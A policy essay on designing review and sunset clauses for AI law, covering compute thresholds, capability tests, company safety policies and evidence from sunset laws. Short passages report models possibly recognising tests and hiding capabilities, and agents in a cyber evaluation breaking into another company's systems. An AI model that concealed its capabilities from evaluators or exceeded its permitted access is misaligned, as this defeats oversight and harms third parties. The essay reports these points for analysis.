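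A review clause tied to a condition adjusts to the pace of change. If frontier training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, a clause that required a review after every tenfold increase would trigger one every 17 to 20 months. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, reviews would come about every 40 months. But the clause works only if its indicator tracks capability. If better algorithms produced the worrying capability in a model trained with modest compute, the clause would not trigger a review, while a fixed date eventually would.

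Legislators also have to know a good deal in advance to write a condition. Kamin separates laws that adjust themselves, as when tax brackets rise with inflation, from "alarm bells" that only prompt the legislature to act. A self-adjusting law needs a measure of change and a suitable response to it, while an alarm needs only the measure. A capability trigger that ordered a review would be an alarm, so its drafters would not have to decide years ahead what the new rule should be. This is an advantage in AI law, where some of the most relevant findings cannot be put into a formula. Kamin makes the same point about climate policy, where a carbon tax could respond automatically to emissions but not to new research on how sensitive the climate is.

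Kysar suggests how legislators choose among these devices. Those who want to control policy and can foresee the relevant changes fairly well can use self-adjusting laws. Those who want control but know little about the future tend to use sunset dates or other prompts. Those who know little and do not insist on control delegate to an agency. The nine clauses in the previous section fit this pattern, since they all depend on dates or official discretion. Their drafters may have avoided capability conditions because they did not know which ones to write.

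A drafter can combine triggers. A clause could call for a review every two years or after a stated test result, whichever came first, and let the regulator start one earlier. The date would still prompt a review if the test missed advances in AI, and the test result would prompt an earlier one if AI advanced faster than expected. Such a clause would cost more to run than a date alone and would give developers less certainty.

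### What happens if nobody acts

Temporary and permanent laws can contain the same rules. Gersen notes that they differ only in their default, which is whether they expire or continue if the legislature does nothing. He adds that this difference has large effects because passing any law is so difficult. A duty to review can at most produce a report, so the default matters more when officials never write the report or nobody acts on it.

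Underhill and Ayres describe two versions of a conditional sunset that show how much the default outcome matters when legislators don't act. In both, the law lapses unless an evaluation finds it effective. In one version, a favourable finding only permits the legislature to renew the law, so the law still ends if legislators are deadlocked. In the other, a favourable finding keeps the law in force, so it survives the same deadlock.

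| Default | Who gains if nobody acts | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| The rule lapses | Its opponents | Its supporters |
| The rule tightens | People who want stricter rules | The companies it covers |
| The rule loosens | The companies it covers | People who want stricter rules |
| The rule continues | Depends on how conditions have changed | Whoever the change has hurt |

Leaving a rule unchanged can favour different companies as the technology develops, even though it looks neutral. If the EU keeps its compute threshold where it is, developers whose models exceed it without being near the frontier lose, while a company that builds a dangerous model below it gains.

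The default also affects who supplies the evidence. If a developer's permission ends unless it shows that its model is safe, the developer has a strong reason to run the tests and hand over the results. If the permission continues by default, a regulator that wants to restrict the model has to find the evidence, and the developer holds much of it.

However, a harsh default does not guarantee action. Kamin distinguishes soft alarms, which only inform legislators, from loud ones, which make the law worse until they act. A soft alarm can help when legislators have overlooked a problem, but not when someone who can block a bill prefers the status quo. A loud alarm may overcome that resistance, but if negotiations fail, everyone has to live with a policy that legislators designed to be bad. An automatic ban on new models after a missed review would carry this risk.

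Legislators also cannot make a default permanent, because a later legislature can cancel a trigger by passing an ordinary law. Kamin concludes that preset triggers have force mainly when legislators are divided. If one chamber wants to keep the consequence, the other cannot remove it alone. Once everyone with a veto wants to remove it, they do. A tightening rule would therefore be most at risk if it hurt all sides at once, for example by holding back a country's leading AI companies when legislators of every party feared losing to a foreign rival.

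### Planned adaptation

Some scholars accept most of these objections and treat them as design problems. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, use the term "planned adaptation" for programmes that revise their rules when new knowledge appears and also take steps to produce that knowledge. An ordinary review duty lacks this second element. In the worked example, everybody learned the truth by the end of the first period at no cost. In reality, somebody has to pay for the research, start it early enough and make sure it addresses the question the reviewers will face.

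In their work on "adaptive regulation", Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener distinguish planned reviews that leave the decision to officials from rules that adjust automatically. The idea has spread well beyond pollution control. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), the International Risk Governance Council's report on its 2016 conference, covers autonomous cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

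An agency can go further and design a rule so that applying it produces evidence of whether it works. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* (2019) places this near the top of a hierarchy of regulatory learning that begins with knowing the relevant precedents. An AI regulator could, for instance, require outside testing for a randomly chosen half of the models just above a threshold, then compare how often serious faults came to light after release in each half. Reviewers could then use that comparison instead of relying on competing claims by companies and their critics. The Regulatory Review also warns that changing a rule has its own costs, so a review should not treat every possible improvement as a reason to amend.

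Planned adaptation answers some objections better than others. A budget and a fixed schedule make it easier for an agency to hold reviews, and published procedures reduce uncertainty for investors. Evidence gathered in advance makes it harder for lobbyists to mislead officials. But planned adaptation does little to prevent overrides, because a legislature can cut the research budget or postpone the review as easily as it can cancel a trigger. It also assumes that the research can measure what the rule is about.

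### Predictions

If the theory is right, the records of other fields should show several patterns:

1. Officials miss more reviews when the rule continues regardless than when it would lapse. If they are equally punctual in both cases, the default matters less than the theory implies.
2. Legislatures act on most sunset dates but usually renew the law with few changes, because the deadline makes them vote without making them examine the law. Sunsets should do more where expiry is a real possibility, as Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* reports for American states.
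3. Triggers based on a clear number fire as written, but legislators override them once the consequence hurts everybody whose vote they need. A painful trigger that survived such a coalition would count against Kamin's view.
4. Reviews change rules more often when the law has paid for new research beforehand than when officials start collecting evidence after the review falls due.
5. Companies deliver promised evidence late when they can keep selling in the meantime, and sooner when their permission would end without it.
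6. Changes made after reviews tend to favour groups that can afford to take part every time. If poorly funded groups do equally well, repeated reviews are less open to capture than Kysar's account of tax extenders suggests.

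## Whether AI capability can be measured well enough to trigger a legal review

A capability trigger requires someone to establish what an AI model can do, either by inferring it from the resources used to build the model or by testing the model directly. Legislators have mostly chosen the first method and AI companies the second. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company's own safety thresholds do not depend on legal compute thresholds, but that the framework it wrote to comply with the law uses them.

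### Why legislators chose training compute

Working out training compute takes little more than multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is therefore about 53,000 chip-weeks, or 4,400 such chips running for twelve weeks. A developer has to arrange for that many chips in advance, and the company that rents them out can check the figure afterwards. Cutting compute to stay under the threshold is also unattractive, because it usually produces a weaker model.

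Compute also tracks capability, though imperfectly. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as training compute rises, a relationship they call a scaling law. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of arithmetic in GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Smaller versions scored close to zero, and scores then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 training operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying ability grows steadily. Even if they are right, regulators often care about all-or-nothing results, since a cyberattack that fails at the last step does little damage.

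The best argument for using compute is that a law requiring dangerous-capability tests for every new model would make start-ups pay for thousands of tests on models that obviously lack those capabilities. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* therefore recommends using compute as a first filter, as Arnold and Bernardo do, and basing any restrictions on the test results.

A filter that picks out models for a closer look can still be useful if it picks too many, but a revision trigger has to show when the rule itself has gone out of date. Compute is a poor guide to that because its relationship to capability keeps changing.

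### How a fixed threshold drifts

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% range of four- to sixfold), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At those rates, the largest training run grows tenfold every 15 to 20 months, so a threshold that only the leading model reaches today will have to be ten times higher to single out the leader in about a year and a half.

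Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If they have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, the estimate used earlier, then matching an existing model takes about 40% of the compute it took the year before. The table also shows a faster decline, to a third each year. It starts with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a leading model that just reaches it.

| Years later | Largest training run (FLOP) | Compute needed to match the original leader, at 40% a year | The same, at a third a year |
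|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

After three years, the largest training run uses 125 times as much compute as the threshold, and a developer can match the original leader's capability with 16 to 27 times less compute than the threshold. Legislators therefore can't use a single threshold both to single out the most advanced models and to catch every model with the original capability, because those goals now require thresholds at least 2,000 times apart.

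Lowering the compute threshold enough to keep covering the same level of capability would soon bring in too many models to manage. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. The same study is the source of the projection, mentioned earlier, of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027, with a plausible range of roughly 10 to 80.

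Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models at or above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that it thinks are below it but cannot rule out. The newest models on the list date from around mid-2025, so the true number is now probably much higher. Epoch labels only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and labels ten as speculative, because many developers do not publish enough information to calculate training compute.

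Where details are missing, Epoch often infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, equal to about six months of growth in compute at the frontier. One of those models, Qwen-2.5 72B, used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. Such errors matter less to a regulator that can demand the developer's records than to outsiders checking whether the regulator has missed something.

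Growth in training compute could slow. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of it, and Epoch AI expects developers to reach the longest worthwhile run, about nine months, around 2027. If run length stopped growing and nothing replaced its contribution, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a tenfold increase would take 22 months instead of 17. A law that automatically raised its threshold at the old rate would then raise it too fast.

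### What the compute figure leaves out

After a model's main training run, known as pretraining, developers improve it by training it further on selected examples, rewarding it for good answers and teaching it to use tools. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such work can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, though it usually costs about 1% as much as the original run. A model pretrained with 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the EU's threshold, could then perform like one trained with 10^25 to 4 × 10^25.

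The 1% figure dates from 2024 and is probably too low for today's leading models. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, were large enough for the company to pause and restart them separately. The more compute developers spend at this stage, the more it matters whether the law counts it. The EU does count it, along with compute spent on generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because many different companies may keep adjusting the same model and somebody would have to recalculate the total each time. There is no agreed standard for what to count, so the same model could be above one country's threshold and below another's even if both countries set the same number.

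Distillation is even harder to capture in a count of training compute. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model acquires some of the large model's abilities with a fraction of the compute. Counting synthetic data adds the compute used to produce those answers, but most of the compute goes into training the large model, and the EU's explanatory text does not mention that training.

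A model's capability also depends on how much compute its user gives it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, do better on many tasks when given more time, although their training compute stays the same. For this reason, Epoch does not apply its benchmark method to them. Transformer suggests also counting reinforcement learning compute or inference compute (the compute used to run the model). This would help with reinforcement learning compute, but nobody can know before release how much inference compute a future user will use.

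Heim and Koessler discuss effective compute, which adjusts the raw figure for better algorithms. At the rates above, it would grow about 13-fold a year. They consider it a better stand-in for risk but much harder to measure, because someone has to work out how much each improvement is worth. This extra step removes most of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

### Testing models directly

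Some capability tests are sets of questions that a computer can mark in an hour. Others give a model a long practical task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, or compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. The quick tests are easy to run but provide little evidence about real danger. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most of the quick biology tests. It said that it could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that passing the tests did not show the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies end, more powerful models are available.

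Tests can miss a capability that a model has. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limitations that include the possibilities that this awareness is more common than the company believes and that models have stronger hidden capabilities.

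Test results also depend on chance. If a model completes an attack in 10% of attempts and testers let it try ten times, there is a 35% chance that they never see it succeed. A criminal who makes a few hundred attempts will see it succeed many times.

Tests can also overstate a model's capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of software attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Simulated networks are also usually easier to attack than real ones, because they often have no defenders to notice an intruder and respond.

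Whether a trigger fires can depend on the pass mark. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack with 32 steps. AISI reported that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. That result would have triggered a clause that required one complete success, but not one that required success in most attempts.

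The choice of test can also affect whether a model appears capable enough to trigger a review. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that Astra had a 63% success rate on Irregular's easy challenges, up from 14% for OpenAI's previous model, but that neither model solved any challenge in the top tier. On AISI's hardest simulated network, Astra succeeded in every completed run. Both results can be correct because the tests measure different things, but the answer under a statute would have depended on which test it named.

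A drafter would also have trouble choosing a test that lasts. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that newer models then exceeded that pace too. A legislature that set its threshold three doublings ahead would have expected two years' notice under the first estimate, but only 14 months under the second.

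Developers run most capability tests. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the EU's AI Act lets the companies it regulates decide much of what "systemic risk" means. A state can build the expertise to run tests itself, as AISI has by testing more than 30 advanced systems. But to measure a model's most dangerous capabilities, it needs a version without safeguards, which only the developer can supply. Testing can also cause harm, as when OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation in 2026 broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

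### Thresholds the companies set for themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have used capability triggers in voluntary policies since 2023. Each policy describes dangerous capabilities and commits the company to stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. These policies are the closest thing to a record of how such triggers work in practice.

| Date | Threshold | What the company declared | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
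| May 2025 | Anthropic: help with chemical or biological weapons | Stricter safeguards switched on | Could not rule the capability out |
| June 2025 | OpenAI: "High" in biology | Models approaching it | Trend in its models |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: automating entry-level AI research | Not reached | Tests and subjective judgement |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: "Critical" in cybersecurity | Reached | Benchmarks and expert-led tests |
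| November 2026 | Anthropic: doubling the pace of AI progress | Reached | Expected future models and overall progress |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | Not reached | Assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 |

A company declared a threshold reached because of what a model had done in tests in only one of these six cases. The model was Astra, the first that OpenAI rated "Critical". A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It confirmed the rating on 1 September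 after further tests, including expert assessments in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system. It released the model two days later with added safeguards.

Independent evidence came in December, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models broke into the institute's most secure simulated network in every completed run, while the previous model never did. AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both. The conditions favoured the models, since AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Still, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". The rating was probably right, but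 public confirmation came three months after the model's release.

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the company's threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that it had met the same threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company expects its research to go. A statute would have to specify which kind of finding triggers a review.

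In the same month, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump. Anthropic's experience supports his doubt. Its first policy called for tests with a safety margin that would cover models some way beyond the current one, but in 2024 the company conceded that its techniques did not let it predict that far ahead with confidence.

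Both companies also rewrote their rules as their models improved. Under its first framework, OpenAI would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it dropped that limit and allowed itself to release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). Seventeen months later it released Astra. The old limit might not have blocked Astra, because it applied to the risk left after safeguards, and OpenAI could have argued that Astra's safeguards lowered that risk enough.

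Anthropic's first policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The company has published eight versions since September 2023, and several changes came close to the moment when the old text would have mattered:

- In October 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six.
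- In May 2025, the month it switched on its stricter safeguards, it excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that its security standard had to cover.
- On 10 February 2026 it wrote that ruling out the threshold for automated AI research was "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy and removed the commitment to pause.

Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the last change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic also argued that one company might not be able to achieve some higher-level safeguards alone, and that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Many outsiders saw a broken promise, as Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Both accounts fit the dates, because an unclear threshold is easier to abandon and a company has more reason to abandon it as the consequence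 gets closer.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its research threshold meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. This reading is probably harder to meet, since researchers could become twice as productive while a shortage of chips held progress back. Yet Anthropic declared the threshold met seven months later. At the end of November it also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), although its policy no longer committed it to pause.

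A company can rewrite its own policy quickly, whereas amending a statute takes a legislative vote, so the record probably overstates how easily a threshold set by statute would change. It is a better guide to thresholds that an agency could redefine by itself.

### How sure an official has to be

These measurements are too uncertain to justify an automatic ban, but a review requires much less certainty. In the previous section's invented example, a review cost $1 million and a wrong rule wasted $10 million. If a review would correct the rule when a dangerous capability had arrived, it is worth holding whenever the chance of that arrival is above 10%. If the trigger instead halted development at a cost of $8 million, officials would need to be at least 80% sure that the capability had arrived.

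Existing tests can often establish a one-in-ten chance that a model has a given capability. Anthropic and OpenAI have already moved towards a standard of this kind. Anthropic switched on its safeguards, and OpenAI paused some of its work, when they could no longer rule out a capability. A legal clause could use the same condition and require a review when neither the developer nor the regulator can show that a model lacks a named capability.

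Every leading model now passes the quick biology tests, so a clause based on them would require a review at each release. Officials who kept finding nothing new would soon treat the reviews as a formality. A drafter could avoid this by having each capability level trigger only one review, followed by a harder level, but would then need to define capabilities several model generations ahead. Anthropic tried to define such levels in 2023 but left the higher ones largely undefined because it could not yet tell what they should require.

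Speed also matters, because models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, according to an AISI analysis reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A year-long review would end after the capability had spread to models with safeguards that users can easily remove. A clause triggered by a developer's own statement that it could not rule out a capability would have started the Astra review on 7 August 2026, whereas one that required published test results from a government body would have started it on 1 December.

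## Statistical studies of sunset clauses

Unlike capability triggers, sunset clauses have existed long enough for researchers to collect statistics on them. Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive American sunset laws in 1976, and Israel's Knesset has passed temporary laws since 1949. The studies measure whether laws pass, expire or are renewed, and in a few cases what happened to the economy afterwards. None measures whether a renewed law was better than the one it replaced.

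### Getting the law passed

Comparing bills that have a sunset clause with bills that don't is a poor way to find out whether the clause helps a bill pass, because sponsors may add expiry dates to bills that are already in trouble. Fagan and Bilgel (2015) tried to avoid this problem in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, a study of the US Congress of 2007 and 2008. They used an instrumental variable, a characteristic of the sponsor that should affect whether a bill contains a sunset but not otherwise affect whether it passes. Underhill and Ayres cite the study as evidence that sunsets make passage more likely. The result comes from one Congress and holds only if the characteristic has no other influence on a bill's chances, which the data cannot fully confirm.

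*The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019) reports that Israeli government bills with sunset clauses pass significantly more often than government bills in general. This comparison has the selection problem that Fagan and Bilgel tried to remove, because some temporary bills, such as emergency measures, would probably pass anyway. Legislators' statements in debate are more direct evidence. In Kotler Hadari's *The political turmoil* (2020), the legal scholar Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov describes members of the Knesset who said they would oppose a law if it were permanent but support it if it were temporary. Ministries that could not agree also used temporary laws as a compromise.

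Legislators cast these votes because they were promised that the law would end. A clause that only requires a review doesn't offer that, so it is unlikely to win over many opponents of an AI bill.

### What legislators know when they renew

The most detailed study of temporary laws in practice is a Hebrew article, *שעתן היפה של הוראות־השעה?* (2019). Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit searched Israel's national database of legislation for every law with "temporary provision" in its title and found 607 between 1949 and June 2018. The number rose from 23 in the first decade to 172 in the last, or from about 4% of all new laws to 13%. The true figures are somewhat higher, because some temporary laws lack the label.

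Their analysis of how legislators wrote and renewed these laws draws on a smaller set of 68, which they do not claim is representative. Only nine of the 68 had a clause requiring anyone to evaluate the law's effects. These were six of the 12 laws that the Knesset had passed explicitly as experiments and three of the other 56.

One of the experiments was a 2001 law that let men do voluntary national service. The bill's notes included a promise of research and monitoring, but the section they referred to only allowed the government to extend the programme. Three years later the government asked for an extension and called the programme a success. When a Knesset committee asked why the law should then stay temporary, the welfare ministry's lawyer answered that the government still wanted to examine the cost, and the finance ministry's representative wanted to look at the dropout rate. The committee's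 chair accused the finance ministry of inventing a new test after the fact because it did not want to commit money. The committee granted the extension under protest and asked the government to make the law permanent.

Nobody could show whether the experiment had succeeded, because the law had never defined success. An AI law could have the same problem if it ordered a review of its testing rules without saying which results would count for or against them. Companies could then rightly point to the cost of the tests, while regulators could rightly point to the faults they had found.

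Other renewals were based on even less evidence. Kotler Hadari reports on a provision that let Israeli security guards take their work firearms home. The public security minister could extend it without a vote, and ministers did so repeatedly for five years. Campaigners said nobody had collected data on its effects. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2020, Justice Menachem Mazuz asked, "How long does a temporary provision remain temporary?" Bar-Siman-Tov says that even when the government supplies data, members of the Knesset sometimes receive it on the morning of the debate.

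Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reported in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* that most of the temporary laws in the Israeli research expired. This counts against the common assumption, and the prediction drawn earlier from theory, that legislatures renew nearly all temporary laws. But many of those laws may have ended without anybody reconsidering them. Some applied to a single event or to one parliament's term, and would have ended on schedule whatever anyone had learned. The laws with a fixed duration lasted only a year and eight months on average, and the experimental ones two and a half years, which is little time to put a policy into effect and measure it.

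### Reviews of state agencies

American states mostly use sunsets to review public bodies. In Texas, the Sunset Advisory Commission holds hearings and recommends that the legislature keep, reform or abolish an agency due to expire. The Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) reports that the commission reviewed 13 state bodies in 2024 and 2025 and that the legislature adopted a substantial share of its recommendations. Ballotpedia's *Sunset provision* notes that states have terminated few agencies under these laws. By the 1990s, enthusiasm for sunset laws had faded, and several states had repealed them or switched to performance audits that did not threaten an agency with closure.

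A low closure rate may mean that legislators renew agencies out of habit, or that the threat of closure works so well that agencies fix their problems before the vote. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to compare the changes agencies made in the years before a review with those made by agencies that had no review coming.

Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, offer a version of the second explanation, seeing sunset review as a bargaining tool that legislatures use against the executive. Legislators can carry out a threat to let an agency expire more easily than a threat to pass a new law, as with temporary tax breaks. The legislature may therefore get what it wants from the agency and then renew it, which would appear in the record as a routine renewal.

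A follow-up paper, *Get in line* (Baugus, Bose and Jacob 2021), found that hybrid legislatures, which fall between part-time and full-time ones, are more likely to use sunset laws. This fits the bargaining account, since such legislatures have less time to supervise agencies in other ways. States with sunset laws therefore differ from the others to begin with, which makes the laws' effects harder to measure.

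If the bargaining account is right, sunset review gives legislators more influence over an agency, but the public gains only when legislators use that influence well. An AI regulator whose powers expired every four years would have to pay attention to what the legislature wanted, which might be stronger testing or leniency towards a company with a large data centre in an important district.

### Effects on the economy

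*An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones 2026; journal version 2025) is the most ambitious statistical study. It uses two methods to study American states from 1963 to the early 2020s, and separates three types of sunset: those for agencies, those for individual regulations, and those for regulations that a governor orders to expire.

The first method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in income per person in states that adopted a sunset law with the change over the same years in states that had not. In a made-up example where income per person rose by $12,000 in the first group and $3,000 in the second, the estimated effect of the law would be $9,000. The design is "staggered" because states adopted their laws in different years. The estimate is right only if income would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the law.

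Quandt and Jones use this method to estimate that sunset provisions raised GDP per person by $14,000 in 2022 dollars, or 59.8%. Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute gives a lower average gain of about 27%, or $9,000, within ten years of adoption, and notes that the gains taper off after about five years. The estimated effect shrinks meaningfully when the researchers drop states without a good match, and it is negative for some groups of adopters.

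Even the lower estimate is too large to be believable. A gain of 27% over ten years is an extra 2.4 percentage points of growth a year. American income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year over the long run, so a law requiring legislators to review agencies would have more than doubled a state's growth rate. Something else probably raised growth in the adopting states at about the same time. One candidate is the oil price, which rose steeply in 1979, soon after energy producers such as Texas and Colorado adopted their laws.

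This kind of problem is common. *What To Do (and Not to Do) with Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends* (2023) reanalysed 37 articles that compared groups over time in a similar way, all from three leading political science journals. Only a small minority of the results were highly robust, partly because the articles' assumption of parallel paths was in doubt.

The second method, synthetic control, compares one state at a time with a weighted average of other states that matched its income before it adopted a sunset, to see whether the two diverge afterwards. The only robust result was for Tennessee, a gain of about $3,000 per person after 1991. This figure is easier to believe, but it would also include the effect of anything else that set Tennessee apart from its comparison states after 1991, such as a large new employer.

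The study attributes Tennessee's result to a strict design. According to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, the state's administrative rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them, and its agencies face expiry too. The gains in New Hampshire and Utah, which also have sunsets for rules, were too uncertain to count as evidence. The claim that sunsets work when expiry is credible therefore depends largely on one state, and the explanation came after the result.

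Idaho's experience casts doubt on that explanation. Its rules also faced an annual sunset, but the researcher Schwartz, quoted by the Idaho Freedom Foundation, found that they were "more or less automatically extended" and that agencies may have issued more temporary rules to avoid the burden of review. An annual expiry date is apparently not enough if legislators renew all the rules together.

Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for state policies of this kind and promotes the study as the most rigorous test to date. This is no reason to dismiss the data, which Quandt and Jones have published with their code. But they also write that earlier studies found no gain in efficiency, and no difference in spending between states with more sunset provisions and states with fewer. Those studies measured only correlations, but a real effect of 27% on income should have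 been hard to miss.

Another comparison of all fifty states, *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, found that sunset provisions were the most effective way to reduce the amount of regulation. This is a more plausible effect, since a rule that expires by default survives only if somebody acts to keep it. Requirements to estimate a rule's effect on the state budget, or to present cheaper alternatives, also seemed to help somewhat. A legislator who wanted fewer rules would consider any such reduction a success, but it could include the loss of a useful testing rule, which would be a failure for an AI law meant to prevent catastrophic accidents.

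### The USA PATRIOT Act

State averages do not show what happens at any single renewal. The surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act are a well-documented case. Congress passed the Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 provisions to expire on 31 December 2005. In 2004 it added a temporary "lone wolf" power to monitor foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to any group.

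| Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | Extended the provisions by five weeks |
| 3 February 2006 | Extended them again, by another five weeks |
| 10 March 2006 | Made 14 of the 16 permanent; amended the other two and renewed them with the lone wolf power |
| 31 December 2009 | Extended the remaining three by two months |
| 28 February 2010 | Extended them by a year |
| 28 February 2011 | Extended them by three months |
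| 27 May 2011 | Extended them by four years |
| 1 June 2015 | Let them lapse, then restored them a day later with major changes |
| 15 December 2019 | Extended them by three months |
| 15 March 2020 | Let them lapse |

Seven of these ten dates led to a plain extension, two to amendments and one to a lasting lapse. The two provisions amended in 2006 were section 206, which allowed wiretaps to follow a suspect from phone to phone, and section 215, which let investigators demand business records.

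Section 215's sunset dates worked as designed and Congress renewed it on time, but secrecy made an open debate about the most important use of the power impossible. In May 2006, two months after Congress renewed the section, a secret court approved using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress then extended it four times between 2009 and 2011 without changing it, while the public did not know that the programme existed.

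Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013. A bill to end bulk collection failed in the Senate in November 2014, with 58 of the 60 votes it needed to proceed. In June 2015, after the powers had expired, the Senate passed a similar bill, the USA FREEDOM Act, by 67 votes to 32. The expiry probably helped, because opponents of reform could no longer keep the old law by blocking the new one. But the 2014 elections had also changed the Senate's membership, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court had ruled that section 215 did not authorise the programme.

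The lapse in 2020 is weaker evidence that a sunset can remove a bad law, because the three provisions lapsed largely over a dispute about something else. The House and the Senate passed different renewal bills and never reconciled them after President Trump threatened a veto. Much of the dispute concerned the surveillance of a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, for which investigators had used other powers.

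### Replacing the date with a capability

Before a capability clause can trigger a revision, the capability has to appear and an authority has to recognise it. Studies of sunset clauses provide almost no evidence about these two steps, because a date always arrives and nobody disputes that it has. Even if a capability clause worked as well as a dated one once triggered, it would succeed less often overall, because officials would sometimes miss the capability.

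The Israeli laws offer a little evidence on expiry conditions. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit found that 22 of the 68 laws they examined expired on an event instead of a stated date or after a stated number of years. Some of these events were easy to recognise, such as the end of a particular Knesset's term, but others were not. A 1964 law on registering public housing had no expiry clause, and readers had to infer from its definition of "public housing" that it would end once builders had finished certain projects. The Knesset kept moving the construction dates in that definition to cover newer buildings, and the law was still in force in 2018.

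An AI capability is closer to the second kind of event. A legislature that wanted to avoid a review could redefine the capability that triggers it, which would attract less attention than cancelling the review. Anthropic and OpenAI have already revised their own thresholds as their models approached them.

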